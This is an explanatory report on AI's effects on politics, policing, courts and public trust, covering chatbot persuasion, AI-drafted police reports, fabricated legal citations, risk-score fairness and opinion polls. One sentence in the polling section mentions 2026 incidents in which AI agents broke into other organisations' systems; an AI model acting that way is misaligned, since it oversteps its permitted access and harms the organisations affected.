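The shift also has to last until people act on it, and the decision has to be close. Suppose 100 million people vote on a proposal, 30 million of them use the same chatbot, and it moves 1% of those users from no to yes. Those 300,000 voters change the margin by 600,000 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. That would reverse a defeat of 49.8% to 50.2%, but not one of 49% to 51%. If half of the effect faded before the vote, it would not reverse either defeat.

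The one-point shift in the field experiment is too uncertain to show whether chatbots pass this test, since its interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. In the example, that range runs from 480,000 voters moving the wrong way to 1.1 million moving the intended way. The upper figure would change the margin by more than two points. Multiplying by a billion users scales up the uncertainty along with the estimate, so the range around "ten million people" runs from 16 million moving the wrong way to 37 million moving the intended way.

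The experiment's main problem was its small sample. To distinguish a one-point shift from zero, the researchers would have needed roughly 18,000 respondents, about seven times as many as they had. They would also have needed a chatbot that pushed everyone the same way, and a survey or an election some weeks after the chatbot stopped. Until somebody runs such a study, small effects across many users are a good reason for companies to test their chatbots, but they aren't evidence that chatbots have changed the result of any vote.

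### Warning people first

A warning might reduce the effect of a persuasive chatbot without any change to the model. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short text on 3,208 Americans. The text said that language models can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

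In one experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbot argued against the participant's view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Across both experiments, the warning reduced attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the chatbot would argue was no more effective than the general warning.

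This is more encouraging than the result for writing assistants, where warnings about bias did not help, perhaps because people can recognise a chatbot's argument as an argument, while a suggested phrase feels like their own. The benefit was modest, at about two points on a 100-point scale. The warning also appeared directly before the conversation, when it was hardest to ignore, so a permanent line of small print under a chat window would probably do less.

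The warning did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI, but the experiments did not test whether the warning made them better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If it makes people resist everything a chatbot tells them, they will resist accurate corrections of their mistakes as well as propaganda. Orchinik and Rand recommend further research on this, including on conversations that help people abandon false beliefs.

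Their finding may also apply to the field experiment, where the consent form could have acted as a warning. If the form halved the effect of the hidden arguments, the effect without it would have been about 0.07 standard deviations instead of 0.034. This is a guess, because people had read the form weeks earlier, but even 0.07 would be much smaller than the effect of an open conversation.

### Conversations that reduce hostility

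Chatbots can also change how people feel about their political opponents without changing their views on policy. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans choose an issue and explain their position. Each then had up to four exchanges with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers randomised the chatbot's party and opinion separately, which is difficult with human partners because the two usually go together.

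They measured hostility as the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other, which averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. The table shows how much smaller the gap was after each kind of conversation than after one with a chatbot from the person's own party that agreed with them.

| Chatbot's party | Chatbot's opinion | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
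| The other party | Agreed | 5.3 points |
| The person's own party | Disagreed | 3.1 points |
| The other party | Disagreed | 3.0 points |

An opponent who agreed made people feel warmer towards the other party. An ally who disagreed mainly made them cooler towards their own, which narrows the gap between their feelings towards the two parties but is a less obvious improvement. The effect of an opponent who disagreed disappeared when the researchers looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's opinion. People's positions on the issue did not change significantly in any group.

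Every group in the experiment had a political conversation, so the experiment can't fully separate any benefit of surprising conversations from any harm done by a chatbot that shares a person's party and agrees with them. The possible harm matters because flattering chatbots behave in a similar way. The earlier experiment comparing chatbots with deliberative polls found that ordinary political conversations left the gap between the parties about the same.

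The effects on hostility had disappeared when the researchers surveyed participants again at least a month later. To sustain them, a company would probably have to repeat the conversations, and it would need a more honest method than having a chatbot pretend to belong to a party. It would also have little commercial reason to do so, because participants found the conversations that challenged their expectations less satisfying. Training a chatbot on users' ratings would tend to make such conversations rarer.

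## Generative AI in policing and the courts

AI-generated text can enter the official record of a criminal case. A police officer may use AI to draft an arrest report, a lawyer to write a motion, and a judge's clerk to prepare the order that decides the motion. Someone should check the text at each step, but each person may assume that someone earlier has already done so.

### From body camera to police report

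Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, launched a report-writing product called Draft One in April 2024. The software transcribes the camera's audio. The officer enters a few details, such as the type of crime and whether anyone was arrested, and a language model drafts an account of the incident, which the officer edits and signs. The Associated Press (2024) reported that the software took eight seconds to draft an Oklahoma City sergeant's report on a search for suspects, which would normally have taken 30 to 45 minutes to write.

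The makers of these tools know about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a system that leaves blanks in the draft that an officer must fill in before submitting it. Axon says Draft One can also include deliberate errors for the officer to correct. These precautions are sensible, but filling in a blank shows only that the officer read that sentence.

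Some errors in AI-drafted police reports are easy to catch. In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the draft report said that an officer had turned into a frog. The police found the mistake themselves, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026). An error such as attributing one man's words to his brother would be much harder to spot.

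Draft One works only from audio, so it misses anything nobody said aloud. Trainers in one police department taught officers to describe what they were seeing and doing while the camera ran. This gives the software more to work with, but it then bases the report on the officer's commentary, even where the video would show something different.

### Do the tools save time?

In Axon's launch publicity, an officer said that colleagues using Draft One spent 82% less time writing reports. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, tested this claim in a preregistered trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use the software and 43 to write as usual. They timed 755 reports from opening to submission, using the department's computer records, and found no significant time saving.

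The trial's main estimate was a saving of 30 minutes, with a margin of error of about 78 minutes either way because a few reports stayed open for an extremely long time. A more informative analysis, which reduces the influence of those reports, estimated 2% less time, with an interval from about 20% less to 20% more. The trial therefore rules out anything close to an 82% cut in the time for the whole job, but not a modest saving.

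Draft One may still have sped up writing the narrative. Officers also have to enter details of every witness, suspect and piece of property, which the software didn't do for them. If writing the narrative took a fifth of the total time, cutting that part by 82% would reduce the total by only 16%, a difference that could easily have gone undetected in the trial.

In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an RTI International interview about the research, Ian Adams said that about half of the officers who used the software believed it saved them time. Officers could therefore tell their police chief that they like the product even if it doesn't free up any hours for patrol. This is also a reason for caution about the Heber City sergeant's claim that the software saved six to eight hours a week.

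Other departments have also been disappointed. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Axon's Draft One after three months because checking the drafts used up much of the time saved on writing them, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In Lafayette, Indiana, officers spent seven months testing another Axon product, Form One, which fills in details such as names and number plates. One officer complained that errors had increased the time needed for a form from 30 seconds to three minutes. Techdirt reported the complaint, citing a Forbes investigation, along with Axon's reply that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product.

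The Manchester trial used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably make fewer mistakes. But an officer would still have to read the draft and compare it with what happened, and a newer model can't shorten that step much unless officers check less.

### Are the reports as accurate?

In a later experiment on report quality, Adams et al. gave 92 experienced police supervisors a selection of 80 reports from a randomised trial, without telling them which ones officers had written with AI. The supervisors couldn't tell the two kinds apart. They rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower on accuracy but approved both kinds at the same rate, about 22%.

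The effect on accuracy was large enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes the tools. The evidence for this effect is only moderate. Supervisors rated six qualities, and if the ratings were independent, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one difference this clear arising by luck. All six estimates were unfavourable to AI, but the same people gave all six ratings, so these are not six separate pieces of evidence. The experiment also measured how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, and comparing each report with its video would be a better test.

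Supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for completeness, as expected, because the software has no visual input. More worryingly, they still approved these reports as often as the others. They didn't know which reports were AI-assisted, so automation bias doesn't explain the approvals. The result suggests that a supervisor's sign-off may add little protection against the faults the software introduces.

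Errors that the supervisor misses may never be tested at trial. Prosecutors use the police report to decide on charges, and more than 95% of criminal cases end in plea bargains, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*. In those cases, no defence lawyer questions the officer in front of a jury. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Ferguson (2025) argues that the software could distort decisions throughout the legal system because so many of them start from the report.

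When a case does go to trial, an officer who used these tools may remember less of what happened. Adams and the other experts in the RTI International interview expect people to recall an event better after writing about it than after reviewing someone else's account. That seems likely, but the Manchester trial measured only time, so nobody has shown how much less officers remember when they use these tools.

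### Laws on disclosure

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose that AI helped write a report. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since May 7, 2025, requires a disclaimer and the author's statement that they checked the report for accuracy. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, police must also keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the report, and record who used the software and which footage it drew on.

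A defence lawyer knows from the Utah disclaimer that AI was involved, and may be able to see from the California records what the software wrote and what the officer changed. Researchers could also use those records to compare thousands of drafts with the footage and measure how often the software makes mistakes and how often officers miss them. Axon or its customers could have done this study before the launch. Neither law requires a department to test a product's accuracy before buying it.

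*Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) advises police leaders in places without rules on police AI to prepare for them. At the end of November 2026, New York legislators were considering how much oversight police AI needs (Wooten, *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). A small but growing number of Michigan departments have adopted report-writing software (KGTV, *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports*, 2026). Prosecutors can also restrict police use of AI without a new law. In King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, they told officers not to use AI for reports for the time being, EFF reported.

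### Fabricated citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A language model can cite a case or source that doesn't exist, because it has learned what citations look like and can produce a plausible name, court and date. The lawyer who signs the document should look up every case. If the lawyer misses a fabricated citation, the opposing lawyers or the judge may notice it.

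The first well-known example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). One lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and a colleague signed and filed the resulting document, which cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the two colleagues submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

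That case was widely reported, but lawyers have kept making the same mistake. Charlotin maintains a public list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with such material. The first two totals in the table come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from Charlotin, and the latest from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

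| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2025 | 149 | |
| December 16, 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The list grew faster after December 2025, but its pace was steady through most of 2026. Since lawyers' use of AI was probably still rising, the share of AI-assisted filings that end up on the list may have fallen. This is uncertain because Charlotin also adds older cases as they come to light.

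Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In most of the lawyers' cases, the court never established which tool they had used. Courts named ChatGPT most often, but they also named products built for lawyers. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put more than 200 legal questions to leading research products, some of which their makers had advertised as free of fabricated citations. The products gave false or misleadingly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions. As with Draft One, the independent test came after the products were on sale, and its results contradicted the marketing.

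### Three cases from 2026

In a Nevada lawsuit, lawyers missed several chances to catch false citations in a motion drafted with AI. Lawyers from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, were suing brothels, and a local lawyer working with them used AI to draft the motion. The defendants pointed out citations that were wrong or did not exist. The plaintiff's lawyers dismissed these complaints as quibbling, then filed a corrected motion that still cited a nonexistent case. Techdirt writer Masnick quotes the judge's order at length. Six of the group's lawyers were on the case and should have checked the local lawyer's citations, but they had not even read the defendants' objections. The judge ordered the group and the local lawyer's firm to pay the defendants' legal fees.

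American courts depend on each side to expose the other's mistakes. The opposing side did so in Nevada, but in a Mississippi case in June 2026, lawyers for both sides filed fabricated citations. *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, 2026) reports that the judge removed the lawyers from the case. If both sides use the same kind of tool and neither checks the results, only the judge is left to catch the errors.

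A lawyer in New Mexico used ChatGPT in the appeal of a murder conviction, and its output included invented police testimony. The state's highest court fined the lawyer, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Invented testimony takes longer to detect than an invented case, because someone has to read the trial record instead of searching a database for a few seconds.

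Penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the cases involving American lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Courts have been harsher with lawyers who hide the problem. One federal appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months and wrote that an early admission might have brought a lighter penalty.

A $3,000 fine is a weak deterrent if lawyers are rarely caught. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping the checks saves a lawyer $500 of time on each filing and leads to a fine once in every 200 filings. The lawyer would save $100,000 for each $3,000 fine. This example leaves out damage to the lawyer's reputation, which may well matter more than the money.

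### What the count leaves out

Charlotin's list leaves out many fabricated citations. It includes a case only if a court discusses the problem in more than a passing reference and Charlotin hears about it. It therefore misses citations that nobody checked, documents that lawyers quietly corrected, and disputes that settled before a judge read the filings.

The total of 2,184 can also overstate the problem. Some entries involve AI use that one side alleged but nobody confirmed, and others record only a warning. Only 116 of the 587 American cases involving lawyers led to a professional sanction. Judges and opponents have also become more alert, so a rising number may partly reflect better detection.

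The count of 1,492 also cannot be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. It is tiny compared with the tens of millions of cases American courts receive each year. Researchers could estimate the rate by drawing a random sample of filings and looking up every citation. If they also sampled filings from before ChatGPT, they would learn how many bad citations lawyers produced without AI.

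### Judges' drafts and published decisions

A judge may catch a lawyer's mistake, but the main safeguards against a judge's own mistakes are the lawyers in the case and a higher court. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a shareholders' lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misreported how other cases had ended. The same month Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The original order had named people who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

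The judges explained themselves in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT without permission, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with the draft. Both said the documents had gone out before the usual review, so neither case shows a judge being fooled by a generated draft he had read carefully. The filings in Nevada had also gone out unchecked.

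In a Georgia divorce case, the trial judge signed an order, which the husband's lawyer had apparently prepared, that relied on two cases that did not exist. Judges often sign orders drafted by the winning side, so a lawyer's fabricated citation can become part of a court's decision even if neither the judge nor the clerks use AI. The wife appealed, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. If she had been unable to afford an appeal, the order would probably have stood.

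These few cases are weak evidence of how often judges' decisions contain such errors. Vaquill's count includes about 20 American entries that involve neither lawyers nor people representing themselves, and only some of those involve judges. But a losing party may be reluctant to accuse a judge of using AI, and a judge can correct an order without explaining why it was wrong.

In a UNESCO survey of judges, prosecutors and other court staff from 96 countries, published in 2024, 44% had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training. A Northwestern University survey published in 2026 found that about 60% of 112 responding federal judges had used at least one AI tool in their work, and about a fifth used one at least weekly. Because the sample was small, the margin of error on the 60% figure is about nine percentage points, and the judges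 who replied may have been more interested in AI than those who didn't.

Guidance for courts has started to catch up with the use of AI. In July 2025, the office that administers the American federal courts issued interim guidance warning against leaving case decisions to AI and telling users to verify its output. Judges in England and Wales have had guidance since December 2023, which holds them personally responsible for anything issued in their name and advises against using chatbots for legal research that they cannot check independently.

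Rules for lawyers are less uniform. The federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered making all lawyers certify how they had used AI, but decided against it. Its reasoning is easy to defend, since lawyers already have a duty to check what they sign. A certificate might remind careless lawyers to check, but it would not stop those willing to sign without reading.

### Automation bias among judges

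Warnings to verify AI output depend on people following them. Automation bias can lead people to miss an error that the system did not flag (an omission error), as when a supervisor fails to notice that a report leaves out a witness. It can also lead them to follow wrong advice despite having evidence against it (a commission error), as when a judge accepts a false summary of a case that is open on the desk.

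The best experiments on judges concern risk scores, which predict whether a defendant will commit another crime or fail to return to court. In an experiment by Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a score and a recommendation in a randomly chosen half of nearly 1,900 cases. The scores had little overall effect on the judge's bail decisions, which is evidence that judges don't simply obey a machine.

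A risk score can still influence judges in ways its designers did not intend. Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 judges a written case about a defendant who was relatively poor or relatively well off, with or without information about risk. The risk information made judges less likely to jail the richer defendant and more likely to jail the poorer one. Testing the score by itself would not have revealed this effect, because it came from how judges combined the score with everything else they knew.

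Neither experiment gave judges a finished document to approve. Judges would probably find a draft order harder to reject than a number, because writing a replacement could take an evening. To test this, researchers could give judges draft orders with planted errors, tell half the judges that a clerk wrote the draft and the other half that AI did, and count the errors each group corrects. Comparing the groups would also show whether judges check AI drafts less carefully than clerks' drafts, which is the question that matters for court guidance.

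### Risk scores and research that came late

Risk scores are an older example of a product that courts adopted before researchers had agreed on what would make it fair. The company Northpointe developed one called COMPAS in the late 1990s, and Broward County, Florida, began using it in 2008. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of more than 7,000 people arrested there. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had classed 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

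Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, since black and white defendants with high scores reoffended at similar rates. Both sides were largely right about the numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova showed why in a paper published in 2017, using this formula:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the share of a group that reoffends. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labels high risk. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score labels low risk.

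The formula follows from counting people. A fraction $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group reoffends and has a high-risk label. For each of these correct labels, there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ incorrect high-risk labels. Multiplying the two gives the fraction of the group with an incorrect high-risk label, and dividing that by $1-p$, the fraction that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

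Suppose a score has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of one group and 40% of the other reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 325 | 260 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 217 | 173 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

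The score is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is about one and a half times as likely to get a high-risk label. The designers could lower group A's false positive rate to 29% and keep the PPV at 0.6, but the score would then miss 57% of the group's reoffenders instead of 35%. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can equalise all of these measures at once. More engineering can make the score more accurate, but people still have to decide which kind of mistake is worse.

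Courts can observe only whom the police arrest, not who commits a crime. If police arrest people in one group more readily for the same behaviour, the recorded rates of reoffending will differ more between groups than the real ones, and a score that fits the records perfectly will still be unfair.

Courts had used the COMPAS risk score for years before the public argument about what fairness required. Some of the necessary research already existed. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists studying whether exams and hiring tests were fair to different groups had found similar conflicts between definitions of fairness, but the people who built and bought risk scores did not apply this work. The history therefore only partly supports the claim that more research would have prevented the problem.

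### The case for using AI

Many people go to court without a lawyer because they can't afford one. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or too little with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Someone facing eviction may have no other source of advice than a chatbot, so one that is sometimes wrong could still leave them better off.

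Generative AI could also leave people who represent themselves in court worse off. They account for 59% of the American cases on Charlotin's list, although nobody knows what share of AI-assisted filings come from them. They usually lack the training and paid databases that lawyers use to check citations, and a court may throw out a valid claim because of a bad filing. The list can't show how many people won a case they would otherwise have lost, because judges have no reason to mention AI when a filing succeeds.

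The evidence on speed is better for lawyers' work than for police reports. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Schwarcz and colleagues had law students do six legal tasks with no AI, with a general OpenAI model, or with a legal product that looks up real sources. Both tools made the students considerably more productive on most of the tasks. The general model led to more fabricated material, but students using the legal product produced about as little as those without AI. This suggests that good design can remove much of the risk of fabrication while keeping the productivity gains.

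Court backlogs will not necessarily shrink if lawyers work faster. If motions take half as long to write, lawyers may file more of them, and judges will have more to read. A court that wants to know whether AI reduces its backlog should measure how long cases take from start to finish. The Manchester police trial, which timed whole reports, shows that time saved on one part of a task can fail to shorten the whole task.

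AI might also make decisions more consistent. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of whether the defendant was sympathetic, which was nearly the opposite of what the judges did. Whether this is an advantage depends on what people want from a judge, since mercy and prejudice both make decisions less predictable. A consistent system would also repeat its mistakes across cases, while different judges make different mistakes.

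### Harm to a case and harm to confidence

An AI error can damage a case without anyone outside the courtroom hearing about it. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's fabricated citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Defendants who plead guilty because of a mistaken police report may suffer much more, and may never learn that software wrote the passage that persuaded the prosecutor.

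Public confidence can suffer even when an error changes nothing in the case. Law360 reported in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that a Delaware court discovered false citations in a brief and fined two lawyers $3,000. Although the court caught the error, someone who reads about it may mainly learn that lawyers file invented cases. Counting news reports of AI errors is therefore a poor way to measure harm to justice, and counting wrongly decided cases would miss this kind of harm to public confidence.

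The most relevant experiments on confidence are in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), in which Benjamin Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked Americans to read about legal proceedings and judge how fair they were. The proceedings were identical except that either a person or an AI system made the decision. Participants considered the human judge fairer. The gap shrank when the AI system held a hearing and when people could understand its reasons. An AI decision with a hearing and understandable reasons could seem about as fair as a human decision without either.

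Participants seemed to prefer a human judge more because they doubted that AI would reach the right answer and consider the case thoroughly than because they felt a machine insulted their dignity. If so, evidence of accuracy could win people over, and stories about AI inventing cases could put them off. But the participants responded to hypothetical cases in which AI replaced the judge completely. It is far more common for a human judge to use AI for a first draft, and the experiments do not show how people would react to that, or to learning about it only after the judge had withdrawn the decision.

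## Public attitudes to AI and trust in institutions

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, in which 64% held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. (AP-NORC is a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago.)

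*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) found that between 55% and 77% of adults in five national polls in 2026 said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The share depends a lot on the question. Each pollster used its own wording, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a 22-point spread when AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 points.

A person can think AI is moving too fast without distrusting the companies that build it. Pew and Gallup have surveyed people more directly about companies and rules. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne worked with the accounting firm KPMG to survey people in 47 countries.

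| Survey | When and whom | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026, 2,140 Americans | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
| Gallup | April–May 2025, 3,128 Americans | Whether to keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
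| Pew | August 2024, 5,410 Americans | Confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% little or none |
| Gillespie and colleagues | November 2024–January 2025, 48,340 people | Willingness to trust AI systems | 46% willing |

The older surveys came before the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, so they may understate today's distrust. But distrust hadn't been rising steadily before then. In another Gallup series, the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Trust was also higher in emerging economies, where Gillespie and colleagues found that 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

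### When slowing down has a price

In Gallup's 2025 survey, 97% of respondents agreed that rules should cover AI safety and security. When asked to choose between keeping such rules and developing AI faster, 80% chose the rules. Support fell when the question included a trade-off, but much less than one might expect if people had agreed only because the rules sounded good.

However, "more slowly" is a very mild sacrifice. Most people can't picture what they would lose if next year's chatbot arrived a year later. A later cure for a disease, or a Chinese lead in military AI, might change more minds. In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial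 intelligence is developing too fast*). But people rated these goals separately, so nobody had to give up one for another. A pollster could learn more by randomly assigning respondents different versions of the same question, each naming a different sacrifice.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

None of these polls shows that companies spend too little on safety. Few respondents are likely to have known what the companies spend, and many had other concerns. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Those trucks would threaten his job even if they were perfectly safe.

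### What AI researchers think

Most AI researchers surveyed, who know the field better than the public does, want more safety research. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 70% of the 1,329 researchers who answered the question said society should give safety research more priority than it currently did. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% in an earlier survey, up from 47% in 2016, but the paper cautions that different definitions of safety may account for some of the rise.

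In each survey, researchers compared the amount of safety research they wanted with the amount being done at the time. Safety research grew a lot between surveys, but the share wanting more barely changed after 2021. Perhaps the problems grew as fast as the research did. Or researchers may nearly always say that a worthwhile subject deserves more attention, especially when the question doesn't specify what would get less. Asking them to divide a fixed budget between safety and capabilities would help distinguish these explanations.

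In a survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

Researchers tend to think the public misunderstands AI. 55% of researchers in the 2023 survey said that people's concerns about future risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet researchers and the public share many of the same worries. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,260 researchers' answers from mid-2024 with a 2023 survey of the British public. The top three harms for both groups were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. After that, the public chose worse customer service, and the researchers chose less contact between people.

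The researchers and the public disagreed much more about benefits. Only 9% of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Among the public, 36% saw no way for AI to improve people's lives; fewer than 1% of the researchers agreed. So a researcher and a member of the public may fear the same harm but disagree about whether the product is worth having.

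When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most, 9% named misinformation and 3% named risks to human existence. Each person could give only one main worry, so more than 3% may take existential risks seriously. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 usable answers came from 99,516 invitations, or 4.3%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey also predates the events of 2026.

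### Doubting real evidence

False information can mislead people who believe it, and it may also lead people to doubt things that are true. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had produced a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport. The crowd was real and numbered in the thousands. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had predicted such claims years earlier and used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit to the person making them.

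The best test of whether politicians benefit from calling true stories misinformation is a set of five experiments by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, published in the *American Political Science Review*. More than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving politicians and then saw an invented response from the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing, and the tactic worked across party lines. It worked when people had read about the scandal but largely failed when they had watched a video of it. The false denials didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

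The result for video is reassuring but probably out of date, because the researchers ran their experiments before anyone could cheaply generate a convincing video of a politician. People who know such videos are easy to make have more reason to accept the denial.

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found in 2022 that people who had read a warning about faked political videos were more likely to disbelieve real ones, and no better at spotting the fakes. A public campaign warning people about AI could therefore make it easier for a politician to dismiss a damaging but real video as fake.

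Lower trust in an institution doesn't always lead people to use it less. In an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Campante and colleagues (2025) showed a random group of readers how hard it is to tell AI-generated images from real ones. These readers' trust in news fell by about 0.1 standard deviations, including their trust in the newspaper. Yet they visited its website 2.5% more often in the following days, and five months later fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. A survey of trust alone would have missed both effects. When fakes are common, a newspaper that checks its pictures is more valuable to readers, even if they trust it slightly less.

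### Officials who hand over judgement

Government offices can also lose trust if officials follow a system's advice without being able to explain it. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the usual example. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments. It used a model to select high-risk applications for checking, and Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials checking them got no information about why the model had flagged a family. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Harsh laws and years of bad human decisions did much of the harm, so the model's share is hard to determine.

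Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test whether officials defer to algorithms. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the experiments. The last experiment had 1,345 civil servants, but it took place soon after the Dutch benefits scandal, which gave them good reason to be wary of algorithms.

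The experiments suggest that officials don't defer to machines more than to human experts, which fits the evidence on judges and risk scores. But the same deference can still do damage when a score is unexplained, because the official has no reasons to pass on to the family, as they would after asking an expert. Nobody has measured how often this happens or how it affects trust.

### Flooded consultations and editors

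Many governments must invite public comments before they change a regulation. One person can now use AI to generate thousands of different comments in an afternoon, which can leave officials unable to tell what the public thinks.

Public consultations were flooded with fake comments before chatbots existed. The American telecoms regulator received more than 22 million comments when it consulted on internet rules in 2017. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. Mass-produced comments tend to look alike, which makes them easier to spot, but language models remove this important defence. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, sent 1,001 generated comments to a consultation on Idaho's health programme for people on low incomes, more than half of all the comments received. When Weiss later showed a sample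 to volunteers, they did no better than chance at telling the generated comments from real ones.

Politicians' inboxes are also vulnerable to AI-generated messages. Kreps and Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3. The reply rate for the GPT-3 emails was less than two percentage points lower. Editors have had a similar problem. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in February 2023 after receiving about 500 AI-generated stories in less than three weeks.

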